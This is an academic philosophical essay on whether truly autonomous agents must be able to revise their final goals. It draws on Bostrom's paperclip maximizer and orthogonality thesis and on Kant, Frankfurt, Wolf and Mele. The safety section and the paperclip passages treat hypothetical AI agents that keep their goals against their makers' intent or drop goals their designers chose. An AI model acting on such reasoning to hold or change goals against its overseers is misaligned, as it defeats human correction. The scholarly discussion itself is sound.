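# The claim that truly autonomous agents must be able to revise their own goals

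## What the claim says and what would make it true

Autonomy means self-rule, and philosophers disagree about how much of itself an agent must rule to count as autonomous. On one demanding view, a truly autonomous agent must be able to question and replace its ends as well as choose its means. The view has roots in Immanuel Kant's ethics, and since 2001 it has also figured in the debate about whether a very capable artificial intelligence would keep the goal its makers gave it. Many researchers in this debate hold that a rational agent keeps its goals, and that human changes of direction come more from confusion than from freedom.

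*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) discusses two agents. One is a woman who gives years to a political cause and then leaves it to devote herself to her family. The other, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine whose designers gave it the single goal of making paperclips. It becomes far more intelligent than any human and keeps making them out of whatever matter it can reach. Both agents plan, learn and act without anyone's guidance, but the woman seems to have done something more. She asked whether her cause deserved her commitment, and changed her life once she had an answer. Whether the machine could do the same is a separate question from whether it would, and the two are easy to confuse.

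### Goals and two kinds of autonomy

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final one. Häggström (2021) sets out these usual definitions in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. (Bostrom's book on superintelligence seems never to define "final goal", according to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014).) A machine built to make paperclips buys steel wire because wire becomes paperclips, and it would drop steel at once if aluminium served better. The disagreement is only about revising final goals. No one in the debate objects to an agent changing its instrumental goals, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects intelligent agents to do so routinely as they learn.

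This makes the woman's story harder to interpret than it looks. She may have served the cause only as a way of doing good and now think she can do more good at home, in which case she has changed only her means. Or she may have valued the cause for its own sake but gradually lost her attachment over years of meetings, until she noticed that she no longer cared. That is goal drift, a change that does not come from judging the old goal worse. She has revised a final goal only if she valued the cause as an end in itself, came to judge that it did not deserve to be valued that way, and left for that reason. Häggström thinks it is open to debate whether humans have final goals at all, but we will assume she had one, since otherwise her case has no bearing on the claim.

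Researchers in AI usually write a final goal as a utility function, a rule U that gives each possible outcome o a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In standard decision theory a rational agent then scores each available action a by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose utility, U, is the number of paperclips. A cautious plan yields 1,000 for certain, while a risky one yields 5,000 with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. The risky plan scores 1,500, so the agent adopts it. The agent ranks actions by U, and the formula includes nothing for ranking U itself, though the mathematics does not rule out changing U. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites O. B.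 Vassend's observation that an agent could in principle update its utility function and hold its probabilities fixed, a possibility Vassend thinks the literature has neglected.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, describes a different kind of AI system, whose goal is a state of the world that it either brings about or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips rather than as many as possible. Such a system may have no single final goal. But Dennis knows of no widely accepted mechanism for adding new goals to the set it selects from, so it is no closer to the woman's case than the paperclip machine is.

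Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include judging whether the goal is sensible. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complex goal, and a clever one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, makes explicit that the thesis is about which agents could exist. It requires only one possible design that pursues each goal intelligently, and particular architectures may be unfit for particular goals. A brilliant paperclip maker is therefore possible, but the thesis doesn't address whether such an agent can change its final goal. Bostrom argues separately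 that an agent serves its present final goal best by keeping it.

The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, people who study how humans and robots work together mostly use it to mean the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. A self-driving car has some of this operational autonomy, since it selects the lane and speed while the passenger selects the destination. Totschnig calls this notion "oddly weak" and contrasts it with what he calls full autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. An agent can have a great deal of either with little of the other. The paperclip machine might run every factory on Earth without asking permission and still be unable to decide their purpose. A political prisoner under constant guard has almost no operational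 autonomy, but she can still renounce the cause she was imprisoned for.

### Three claims and their premises

What people assert about goals and autonomy comes to three different claims:

1. The autonomy claim: an agent is fully autonomous only if it can revise its final goals.
2. The intelligence claim: every general intelligence, meaning every agent with cognitive ability across all the domains in which humans are able, can revise its final goals.
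3. The use claim: an agent that can revise its final goals will at some point do so.

Totschnig states the idea behind the autonomy claim briefly, when he denies full autonomy to any agent with a "predetermined and immutable" goal. Spelt out, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. An agent is fully autonomous only if it decides by itself what its final goal will be.
2. If something else gave an agent its final goal and the agent cannot change it, the agent has not decided by itself what that goal will be.
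3. Every agent starts with a final goal that something else gave it, such as a designer, an upbringing or evolution.

It follows that a fully autonomous agent can change the goal it started with, but not that it must always be able to change its goals. Suppose someone chose a new final goal for herself and then made it impossible ever to go back. Her goal would be immutable, but nobody would have predetermined it, so the premises don't imply that she lacks full autonomy.

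The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which comes close to defining "autonomous". Dennis resists this premise with the example of a machine whose fixed purpose is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips while there are too few of them and turns to something else when there are enough. Its highest goal never changes, yet many people would call it fully autonomous, and she thinks philosophers have not settled the word's meaning firmly enough to correct them. If she is right, the autonomy claim is a proposal about how to use the word, and its defenders have to say what the stricter usage is good for.

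The intelligence claim rests on a comparison with human beings. Müller and Cannon point out that Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain of interest, and that thinking about goals is one of the things we do. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up; why not a greater intellect? Their argument runs:

1. A general intelligence has every cognitive ability that humans have.
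2. Humans can reflect on their final goals and revise them in the light of reflection.
3. The ability to do this is a cognitive ability.

The conclusion is that every general intelligence can revise its final goals. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Opponents object to premise 2 by saying that people who seem to revise a final goal never had a settled one. They reject premise 3 because they think human flexibility about final goals comes from confusion about what we want, which a better mind would lack. Totschnig reaches the same conclusion from what a general intelligence would understand about the nature of goals.

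### Having the capacity and using it

The autonomy claim and the intelligence claim can both be true even if the use claim is false. The woman might have a sister who joined the same cause in the same year, also asked whether it deserved her life, listened to the case for leaving, and stayed until she died. The sister would meet the autonomy claim's condition just as well as the woman who left. If full autonomy required actually changing a goal, fickle people would be more autonomous than steadfast ones, which is hardly what anyone means by self-government.

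Suppose the machine is a general intelligence and the intelligence claim is true of it. It can follow the best argument against filling the world with paperclips, and it would give up the goal if it judged the goal to be a bad one. It may still make paperclips for ever, either because it never questions the goal or because it does and decides to keep it. Similarly, Häggström thinks that superintelligent agents would be fully capable of changing their final goals after reflection, but would rarely or never do so outside certain bargaining situations.

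An agent can be able to revise its goals even if it never does and so appears unable to. The capacity depends on what the agent would do in some circumstances, which may never arise, whereas the use claim is about what it does in the circumstances it actually meets. The sister had the capacity because some discovery would have changed her mind, such as learning that the party was murdering its opponents. Anyone who says the machine has an unused capacity needs to describe something similar that would change its goal. If no discovery or argument could ever lead it to drop paperclips on the merits, it lacks the capacity, however clever it is.

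### What "able to revise" means

People also use "able to revise" in three senses, and an argument that is sound in one of them may fail in another.

People who make this claim sometimes mean only that the agent has the means to alter its goal. A program that can overwrite its own utility function has the means. A person does too, though she works more slowly: she can move to another town, keep different company and form new habits, all without thinking her old goal bad. Bostrom describes an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage, because that part will hardly ever affect what it does. The paperclip maker in Arbital's entry can rewrite its entire decision procedure, but it picks each new version by the number of paperclips it expects to result, so its goal stays the same. Dennis observes that an agent with an imperfect model of the world might also change its utility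 function by accident, by taking a step without foreseeing that effect.

In another sense, being able to revise a goal means being able to judge it bad. Häggström calls a thought weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to an agent that can also conclude that it is true. Any superintelligence could consider whether it is bad to kill all humans, because we can. Whether it could conclude that it is bad depends on whether the statement is true, since more intelligence makes a false conclusion harder to reach. The truth of the statement depends on the standard used. Häggström argues that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, an outcome has negative utility if it means fewer wins, and killing everyone with the number of wins unchanged has a utility of exactly zero. To judge its goal bad in any fuller sense, an agent needs a standard that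 does not come from the goal itself. Predicting what humans would call bad does not provide that standard, because Arbital's paperclip maker could do so with extreme accuracy and keep making paperclips.

The full ability to revise a goal is the ability to change it because one has judged it bad. This requires being able to judge goals, being able to change them, and a link between the two, which can be missing. Müller and Cannon recall the old problem of moral insight without moral motivation, in which a person sees what is right but does not try to do it. Similarly, a machine with complete access to its own code might conclude that its goal was worthless and still leave the code alone. If it later deleted the goal only to free some memory, that would not count as revision either, because its judgement did not cause the deletion.

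The autonomy claim needs this full ability. An agent that could alter its goals without being able to assess them might as well choose new ones at random. If it could only assess them, it would have to keep pursuing its goals even when it judged them to be bad. The intelligence claim also needs the full ability, at least if it is to show that general intelligence brings what full autonomy requires, but its premises support some parts of the ability better than others. It follows almost from the definition that a general intelligence can reason about ethics, but not that this reasoning would motivate it. The use claim assumes the full ability and also predicts that the agent will in fact judge against its goal and that the judgement will then take effect.

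Müller and Cannon list four ways in which an intelligent machine might fail to act on a revised goal: it cannot reflect on goals, it can but does not, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act accordingly. A machine that could not reflect would be a counterexample to the intelligence claim. One that could reflect but did not would count only against the use claim. A machine that reflects but never revises is harder to judge, because it would behave the same way whether its goal had passed every test or the tests had no effect on what it pursues. Häggström dismisses the fourth possibility, arguing that an AI's goal is simply what it acts to achieve.

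### Why it matters for the safety of AI

Arbital's entry ties the orthogonality thesis to two practical propositions: people could build a nice AI, and they could also botch the attempt, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice anyway. A machine that revised its goals would undermine both. A machine built to make paperclips might drop that goal before doing much harm, but one built to serve humanity might drop its goal too. Totschnig, who thinks a general AI may very well change its goal, concludes that the fear of the paperclip machine is unfounded, and so is the hope of a superhuman servant under human control.

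The benefit of letting agents revise bad goals need not equal the risk that they will revise good ones. If reflection tends to lead agents towards concern for others, the power to revise is a safeguard against bad goals and only a small threat to good ones. If reflection has no such tendency and leads in no particular direction, it would harm a carefully chosen goal more than it would improve a careless one. Dennis considers a middle course in which people give the machine values it cannot revise but let it revise its goals in light of them. Such a machine might be both fully autonomous and friendly if its makers could specify the values accurately. But if the values took the form of a utility function at the top of a hierarchy, she expects Totschnig to reply that this function is the real final goal and that the machine is therefore not fully autonomous.

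The autonomy claim alone has no consequence for safety, because a designer can accept it and conclude that a machine should not be fully autonomous. If the intelligence claim were true, a designer who wanted a generally intelligent machine would not have that option, because the ability to revise its goals would come with the intelligence. If the use claim were also true, the designer could not count on any final goal to last.

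## Self-government in human beings, from Kant to Frankfurt

The autonomy claim gets its appeal from ideas about human self-government. Philosophers have written about self-government since the eighteenth century, and they disagree about what it requires. Some say a self-governing person must be able to give up her final ends. Others say she only has to endorse the ends she has, which she might do even if she could never have had different ones.

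### Kant's self-given law

The word "autonomy" was first used of Greek cities that lived under their own laws. Kant applied it to the individual will in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he defined it as the property of the will "through which it is a law to itself". He objected that earlier moral philosophers saw people as subject to duty but looked for the source of duty outside the person's own will. A law from outside, he argued, moves someone only if she has an interest in obeying it, such as fear of punishment, and she loses her reason to obey when she loses that interest. Kant called this heteronomy, rule by something other than oneself. He concluded that a duty can bind unconditionally only if the person under it is also its author.

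For Kant, the law that the will gives itself is the categorical imperative, the supreme principle of morality. It requires us to act only on a maxim (the principle behind an action) that we can at the same time will as a universal law. Because the law has to hold for every rational being, nobody's tastes or ambitions can shape it. All rational beings give themselves the same law, much as everyone who adds correctly gets the same sum. Readers often take Kantian autonomy as a licence to choose any goal, as if a person could make and repeal her own law the way a parliament does, but Kant's text doesn't support this. Suppose someone borrows money on a promise to repay that she knows she can't keep. Her maxim fails because nobody would lend on such promises if everyone made them, and she can't make it permissible by adopting a different law.

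In the third chapter of the book, which Jonathan Bennett's English version (2005) lays out in steps, Kant argues that a free will must follow a law, and he calls a lawless one an absurdity. He reasons that a will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. Outside causes don't direct a free will, so it must follow a law of its own, which Kant thinks can only be the moral law. He also notices that he seems to be arguing in a circle, using freedom to explain morality and morality to explain freedom. To escape the circle, he argues that we consider ourselves from two standpoints. We see ourselves as parts of nature, acting because desires cause us to, but also as reasoners who can't help regarding our conclusions as our own work.

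The common reading fits least well with what Kant calls a holy will, whose maxims necessarily agree with the moral law. Such a will has no duties, because nothing in it inclines it to act against that law. If autonomy meant being able to choose any goal, a holy will would have very little of it, yet Kant calls it absolutely good and says it is necessarily in harmony with the laws of autonomy.

Kant cares about the freedom to set ends. He says that rational nature differs from the rest of nature in setting itself an end, and he later added, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), that other people can force me to act towards an end but can't make me adopt it. But in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he separates the capacity to set ends, find means and arrange them into a happy life from the capacity to give oneself moral laws, and autonomy belongs to the second capacity. He also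 thinks that every human being has her own happiness as an end by nature, and he never suggests that we would govern ourselves better if we could get rid of it. His account requires the ability to set any personal end aside when pursuing it would break the moral law, which is much less than the ability to replace one's ends. If the woman who left her cause did so because the party was using people as mere means, she exercised Kantian autonomy. If she had just come to find family life more worthwhile, Kant would see a choice between two permissible ends.

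### Frankfurt on wanting what one wants

Nearly two centuries later, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to describe self-government without bringing in morality in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He observed that people have desires about their desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without ever wanting the craving to make him take it. When a person does want a particular desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. An agent that has no second-order volitions is a "wanton". A wanton may reason extremely well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his wants moves him.

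Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, struggles against it and always loses. Because he wants to act on his desire to abstain, he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade.

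On this theory, a person's will is free only if she is free to have the will she wants, meaning that whichever desire moves her, she could have made a different one effective instead. The willing addict fails this test because his craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt also holds that he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to be effective. Freedom of the will therefore requires being able to have a different will, while acting of one's own free will requires only endorsing the desire one acts on. Anyone who cites Frankfurt in support of the autonomy claim has to say which of these they mean by autonomy.

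Even the stricter standard is not quite the ability to revise a final goal for reasons. The unwilling addict may have the same final ends as his doctor and merely lack control over a craving. Frankfurt also places no restriction on the grounds of a second-order volition, so a person who changed direction on a whim could meet his standard. If Bostrom is right that an agent serves its goal best by keeping it, the paperclip machine prefers to go on being moved by its desire for paperclips, since that leads to more paperclips. It then has something very like a second-order volition and resembles the willing addict more than the wanton, although its skill and lack of self-examination make it look like a perfect wanton. Watson would give this second-order volition little weight, because he thinks a higher-order desire is simply one more desire, with no special authority.

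### Dworkin, Rawls and Korsgaard on reflection

Gerald Dworkin's early work on autonomy, like Frankfurt's essay, gave a central place to identifying with one's own motives. One problem is that a person at odds with her motives could become autonomous by lowering her standards, as a prisoner might by learning to love the prison. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin instead defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. He adds that autonomy includes some ability to alter one's preferences and make them effective, so the unwilling addict doesn't qualify merely by trying to change. Dworkin's account is therefore closer than Frankfurt's to the autonomy claim. But it doesn't require every end to be open to revision at once, because the agent assesses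 some of her preferences using others. Dworkin also leaves open how she uses the capacity, and allows that someone could reflect and then choose a life of obeying orders.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls credits free citizens with the power to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, which he explicitly describes as a more or less ordered scheme of final ends. His example of revision is Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until he converted on the road to Damascus and became Paul the Apostle. A just state treats Paul as the same person with the same rights. This is a demand on institutions, not a test that an agent must pass to count as governing itself. Rawls says people may have attachments in their private lives that they could not, and should not, stand back from and evaluate. The second power he ascribes to citizens, a sense of justice, also limits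 which conceptions of the good they may act on. A designer who uses his phrase to describe an autonomous machine is borrowing from a theory about what governments owe to believers and converts.

Christine Korsgaard, who like Rawls takes a lot from Kant, gives a fuller account of what happens when a person steps back. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she describes someone who notices an impulse to act and asks whether it is a reason. It is a reason only if she can endorse acting on it when she reflects. To do that, she needs what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description of herself under which she finds her life worth living, such as being a mother or a member of a movement. People can shed most of these identities, as the woman who left her cause did, but according to Korsgaard they can't shed the need to have one. She argues that anyone who values herself under any description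 is committed to valuing her own humanity and everyone else's.

In a reply included in the book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen tested this with the example of a gangster who wholeheartedly endorses the Mafia's code of strength and honour. Korsgaard answers that the gangster's obligations are real but limited, and that he stopped thinking too soon. She holds that reflection has its own rule, to continue until no further question arises, and that if he followed it he would leave the Mafia. So endorsement in her sense is worth something only if the agent could have withheld it. Her account requires that agents be able to change particular ends, even those central to their whole lives, but not that they be able to stop valuing humanity, since she thinks reflection always leads back to it.

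### Cares that a person cannot give up

Frankfurt moved away from the idea that more options make a freer will. In essays from the 1980s on, beginning with *The Importance of What We Care About*, he argued that some things are so important to us that we cannot help caring about them, or cannot bring ourselves to betray them. He called this volitional necessity. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't do it, though she hasn't changed her mind about the arguments. The unwilling addict can't do what he thinks best either, but he wishes he could, whereas the mother is unwilling to overcome her attachment or to become someone who could. According to an online *Book Review* of Frankfurt's collection, a person under volitional necessity does not typically feel that something has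 overcome her will, because the compulsion is her will or is at least compatible with it.

Frankfurt argues, roughly, that such necessities can be part of autonomy because a will with nothing fixed in it would be too empty to govern anything. To decide what to care about, a person has to judge what is important. *Toward Post Cartesian Theology Part 3* (2007) quotes Frankfurt as saying that nothing is important to someone unless it makes a difference she already cares about. So she has to start from something she cares about. If she could drop any of her cares at will, nothing about her would settle which to keep, and her choice would be arbitrary.

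*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* defends the opposite view, that autonomous cares require real alternatives, and objects that Frankfurt relies on particular psychological claims about how some kinds of liberty undermine autonomy. As the title indicates, norms might guide someone in forming her cares without making any of them inescapable. Frankfurt may well be right that something has to stay fixed whenever a person deliberates about her ends, but it doesn't follow that the same thing has to stay fixed every time. Someone could rely on her love for her family while she reconsiders her politics, and years later rely on her politics while she reconsiders her family. Frankfurt's point does count against an agent who could question all her ends at once, but hardly anyone has claimed to be able to do that.

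Susan Wolf reached a similar conclusion by considering moral responsibility. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) holds that a person who does the right thing for the right reasons is free, in the sense that responsibility requires, even if she could not have done otherwise, but that a person who does wrong is free only if she could have. In one of Wolf's later examples, two equally good swimmers on different beaches each see a child in trouble, think that the child needs help and swim out. One of them could have stayed on the beach and the other, given what she cares about, could not, but it would be strange to think less of her rescue for that reason.

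In *Freedom Within Reason*, Wolf (1990) holds that the freedom worth wanting is freedom from whatever prevents us from choosing how to live with a proper appreciation of the world, and that some forces beyond our control help us to have that appreciation. *Freedom and Reason*, an essay on her work, reports that she asks why anyone would want the ability to act against the good and the true. This is a hard question for the autonomy claim, because an agent with a good final goal gains nothing obvious from being able to abandon it.

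Her argument depends on the words "for the right reasons", though. A third swimmer might have a compulsion to swim towards anything bobbing in the water, and would have gone out just as promptly for a buoy. She also saves the child, but nobody would call her a model of freedom. Wolf's committed swimmer, by contrast, would have stayed on the beach if the child had been playing. Although she couldn't have acted otherwise as things stood, she could have if there had been a reason to. That conditional ability is very close to what the full capacity to revise a goal needs, so Wolf's asymmetry is a much better argument against requiring agents to use that capacity than against requiring them to have it.

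### Luther at Worms

The usual example of someone who could do no other is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his writings before the emperor and the princes at Worms in 1521. He probably never said "Here I stand", as Forell (1988) points out in *Luther and Christian Liberty*, and Bauer, Varga and Mieth (2017), in *Dimensions of Practical Necessity*, describe the phrase only as "habitually attributed" to him. The rest of the speech is better documented. Luther said that his conscience was captive to the word of God and that he would not recant unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him.

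In one sense Luther could obviously have recanted, since it would have taken only a few words and every external pressure pushed him towards saying them. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes that people don't treat this sort of inability to do otherwise as a deficit, and that it seems to lend weight to the decision. Frankfurt can explain why, because Luther was unwilling to recant and had no wish to be a man who would. On Wolf's view, if Luther was right, he was free even without an alternative, but if he was wrong, he was free only if he could have yielded. A Protestant and a Catholic who both accept her theory might therefore disagree about whether he acted freely. Kant would probably have been uneasy, because a conscience that obeys Scripture as God's command takes its law from outside itself.

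Robert Kane thinks that free will does require alternatives, but he accepts the example of Luther. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he argues that Luther's refusal could be free even if it was inevitable by then, provided that earlier choices he could have made differently had formed his character. On Kane's view, a person must at some point have been able to become a different person, but doesn't need to keep that ability. This fits the premises of the autonomy claim rather well, since they allow for a person who chooses an end and then makes it impossible to go back.

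Luther also told the assembly that a better reading of Scripture would change his mind. But it would have changed his views about the papacy and not his devotion to God, so he was offering to revise only his beliefs and his means. Possibly nothing could have made him give up that devotion as a final end. If so, most people regard a man with one immutable final end as an example of self-government, which counts somewhat against the autonomy claim. A defender can still reply, with Kane, that the devotion was once up to Luther.

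### Values that someone else implanted

In 1982 Watson doubted that endorsement is enough for autonomy, because how a person came by the values she endorses may also matter. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from infancy to enjoy their allotted places, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. Frankfurt had already considered a similar case in a footnote, in which one person deliberately turns another into a willing addict. He thought they may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick two switches for the same lamp are each fully responsible for the light. He later kept to this position, saying that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would still be responsible for what she did with it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

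Alfred Mele disagrees, and his *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over years of reflection, she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers, who give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight and remove any competing ones. Beth wakes up, considers her new priorities and wholeheartedly endorses them. Nothing about her present psychology distinguishes her from Ann. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in her devotion to philosophy but Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to control her own mental life. If he is right, no account of autonomy based only on the structure of a person's current desires can be complete.

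Mele's diagnosis also includes Beth's inability to shed her new values. If she could shed them, and decided after a year of reflection to keep them, it would be much less natural to say that the dean was still running her life. Ann may be equally unable to shed her values, but she acquired them through her own thinking. So the ability to revise an end seems to matter most when a person had no part in acquiring it. This conclusion is weaker than the autonomy claim, which makes no exception for unchosen ends that happen to suit us.

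An obvious objection to Mele is that everyone begins like Beth. Small children take on values before they have any capacities for someone to bypass, so Mele needs to explain how an ordinary upbringing differs, other than in speed, from what the dean did to Beth. One answer is that a decent upbringing develops the ability to question what it teaches. Wolf used a harder case in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, learns to admire his father and grows up to imprison and torture people as his father did. Nobody brainwashed him, and he is the sort of person he wants to be. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. For her, the origin of a value matters less than whether the person can still recognise a mistake. A machine has no capacities for its makers to bypass when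 they give it its first goal, so it is closer to JoJo than to Beth.

### A Kantian argument about machines

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply an account of the Kantian kind to artificial agents. They think that people who fear autonomous machines have confused autonomy with independence from human control, and they cite the philosopher Alan Donagan, who called it "a vulgarity" to equate autonomy with the power to do as one likes. Their argument has three premises:

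1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for the coherence of reasons.

It follows that no autonomous action is unethical. (Hooker and Kim write "if" where the first premise has "only if", but the conclusion needs the stronger wording, and their definition of action supplies it.)

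The first premise rests on a distinction between actions and mere behaviour. A mosquito's bite has only a chemical and biological explanation. If I hold my breath to stop my hiccups, my nervous system explains what I do and so do my reasons, and it is an action because it has both explanations. The distinction comes from Kant's two standpoints. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that they can't give a full argument for it and invite readers to consider what follows from it.

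The third premise is the most open to doubt. They derive it from what they call the universality of reason: if certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. So when I lie because deceiving people is convenient, I am deciding that everyone should lie when it is convenient. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, so my policy would defeat my purpose of deceiving people. They conclude that my reasoning contradicts itself and so can't explain what I did. This test still allows some lies. The office workers in Amsterdam who lied to the Nazi police about Anne Frank's family pass it, because their lie would still have avoided giving the family away even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

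A swindler can accept most of this. She can agree that her reasons would justify the same lie in anyone else without deciding that everyone should lie or assuming that they will. She is counting on other people's honesty. Her lie can also be explained by her wanting the money and expecting her victim to believe her. Hooker and Kim concede that reasons can explain an action without being good reasons, and it is hard to see why reasons that explain an action must be ones that everyone could act on at once. If the swindler's lie isn't an action, it is also unclear how anyone could blame her for it. McDonald similarly objects that Korsgaard's approach leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or irrational acts.

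Hooker and Kim's account also supports the autonomy claim less than its title suggests. They describe a truly autonomous machine as one that draws up its own plans, gives reasons for them, and drops those that fail the ethical tests. A truly autonomous ambulance, for example, would have to work out that drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance used them on routine trips, and so keep its own siren off on those trips. The account doesn't require the machine to choose or change its final goal. Its makers could fix that goal permanently, and the machine would still be truly autonomous as long as its plans for pursuing the goal passed the tests.

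It's uncertain whether the tests would restrain the paperclip machine. The machine acts because some matter could become paperclips. If every agent acted for that reason, there would be more paperclips, so the plan doesn't defeat its own purpose. Hooker and Kim also have a principle against interfering with other agents' plans. They argue that anyone who interferes must endorse the same interference with herself and so contradict her own decisions. But they treat plans as conditional. A robot that pulls you out of the path of a car doesn't violate your autonomy, because your plan was to cross only if no car was coming. The machine's plan could likewise be to keep working unless another agent would make more paperclips out of its parts. It could then consent to being dismantled on the same terms it applies to everyone else, without contradicting itself.

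## How a final end could be revised for reasons

An agent seems to need a standard by which to endorse, question or give up an end. Means are easy to judge by how well they serve their ends, but a final end serves no further end. Suppose a surgeon asks whether surgery deserves the rest of her life. If she judges it by how many people it helps, then helping people looks like her real final end, and surgery only a means to it. If she judges it by no standard at all, her answer would be arbitrary.

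Spelt out, the puzzle has three premises:

1. An agent revises a final end for a reason only if she judges it by some standard.
2. The only standards she has for judging an end are her other ends.
3. If she gives up one end by the standard of another, she was pursuing it only as a means to the other.

It would follow that nobody ever revises a final end for a reason, and that people who seem to do so have either changed their means or changed the end for no reason.

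The view of reason behind this puzzle is instrumentalism, the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't (Fehige, *Instrumentalism*, 2001). David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) opens with Bertrand Russell's remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

### A regress of standards

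Gary Watson found a version of the puzzle in Frankfurt's theory that people govern themselves through desires about their desires. In *Free Agency* (1975), he asked why a second-order desire should settle anything. A person could be indifferent to which of her second-order desires prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton is indifferent to which of his cravings does. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt had said that she can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there.

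Watson proposed that valuing something differs from wanting it. People deciding what to do mostly ask which course is most worth taking, and seldom which desires they would like to have. So the standard comes from a person's judgements about what is worthwhile, and she doesn't have to appeal to higher levels of desire to find it. She can still ask what she judges those values by. Watson accepted that she can disown one set of ends only from the standpoint of another set that she keeps.

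Galen Strawson generalized the regress in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). He argued that people do what they do because of the way they are, so to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are. They would therefore need to have chosen their own character for reasons, using some principles of choice. They would also have to be responsible for those principles, which they must have chosen using earlier principles, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concluded that true self-determination is impossible.

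An agent can revise an end for a reason without passing this test. Someone raised to value honesty might leave her political party because she discovers that it lies to its members. She didn't choose to value honesty, so by Strawson's test she isn't ultimately responsible for leaving, but she has still acted on a reason. His argument does create a problem for anyone who says that a fully autonomous agent decides its final goal by itself. If that means choosing the standards it judges goals by as well as the goal, no agent has ever been fully autonomous. Defenders of the autonomy claim therefore need a less demanding reading, on which an agent may start from standards it did not choose.

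### Making a vague end specific

One of Schmidtz's characters, Kate, makes medicine her life's work, and her story can be told to suit each of the main replies to the puzzle. Suppose first that she leaves school wanting to spend her life helping the sick. She wants this for its own sake but can't yet act on it, because she hasn't decided what would count as helping them.

Aristotle said that we deliberate about what is "toward the end" and not about ends. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that "toward the end" covers two relations. A cloak is toward the end of warmth because it causes warmth, but other things are toward an end because they are part of what achieving it consists in. On this reading, Aristotle thought practical wisdom includes working out what the end is. Aurel Kolnai had gone further in 1962, reversing Aristotle's saying in the title of his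 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*.

Millgram (2008) gives an engineering example in *Specificationism*. In the 1970s and 1980s, French public bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping. The idea is easy to be enthusiastic about, but it was not specific enough to build. No supplier could bid to make a part until someone had finished deciding what the system would be.

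Kate is in a similar position. She visits hospitals, talks to doctors, and decides that helping the sick means treating particular patients and answering to them for the result. She hasn't deduced this from her original end, since a friend who started with the same end might decide it means vaccinating whole districts. She also hasn't picked the most efficient means, because the friend may well save more lives. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as an alternative to both deduction and choosing means. He thinks it is possible because the ends and norms we start with are not strict universal rules that already cover every case.

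Schmidtz doubts that this counts as deliberating about ends. We can deliberate about whether to run two miles without asking whether to exercise, and about which tie to wear without asking whether to wear a suit. The objection is good when the end is already fairly definite. But before Kate thought about it, she would have been content with a post in vaccination, and now she would turn one down. What she pursues for its own sake has changed, and she can give reasons for the change.

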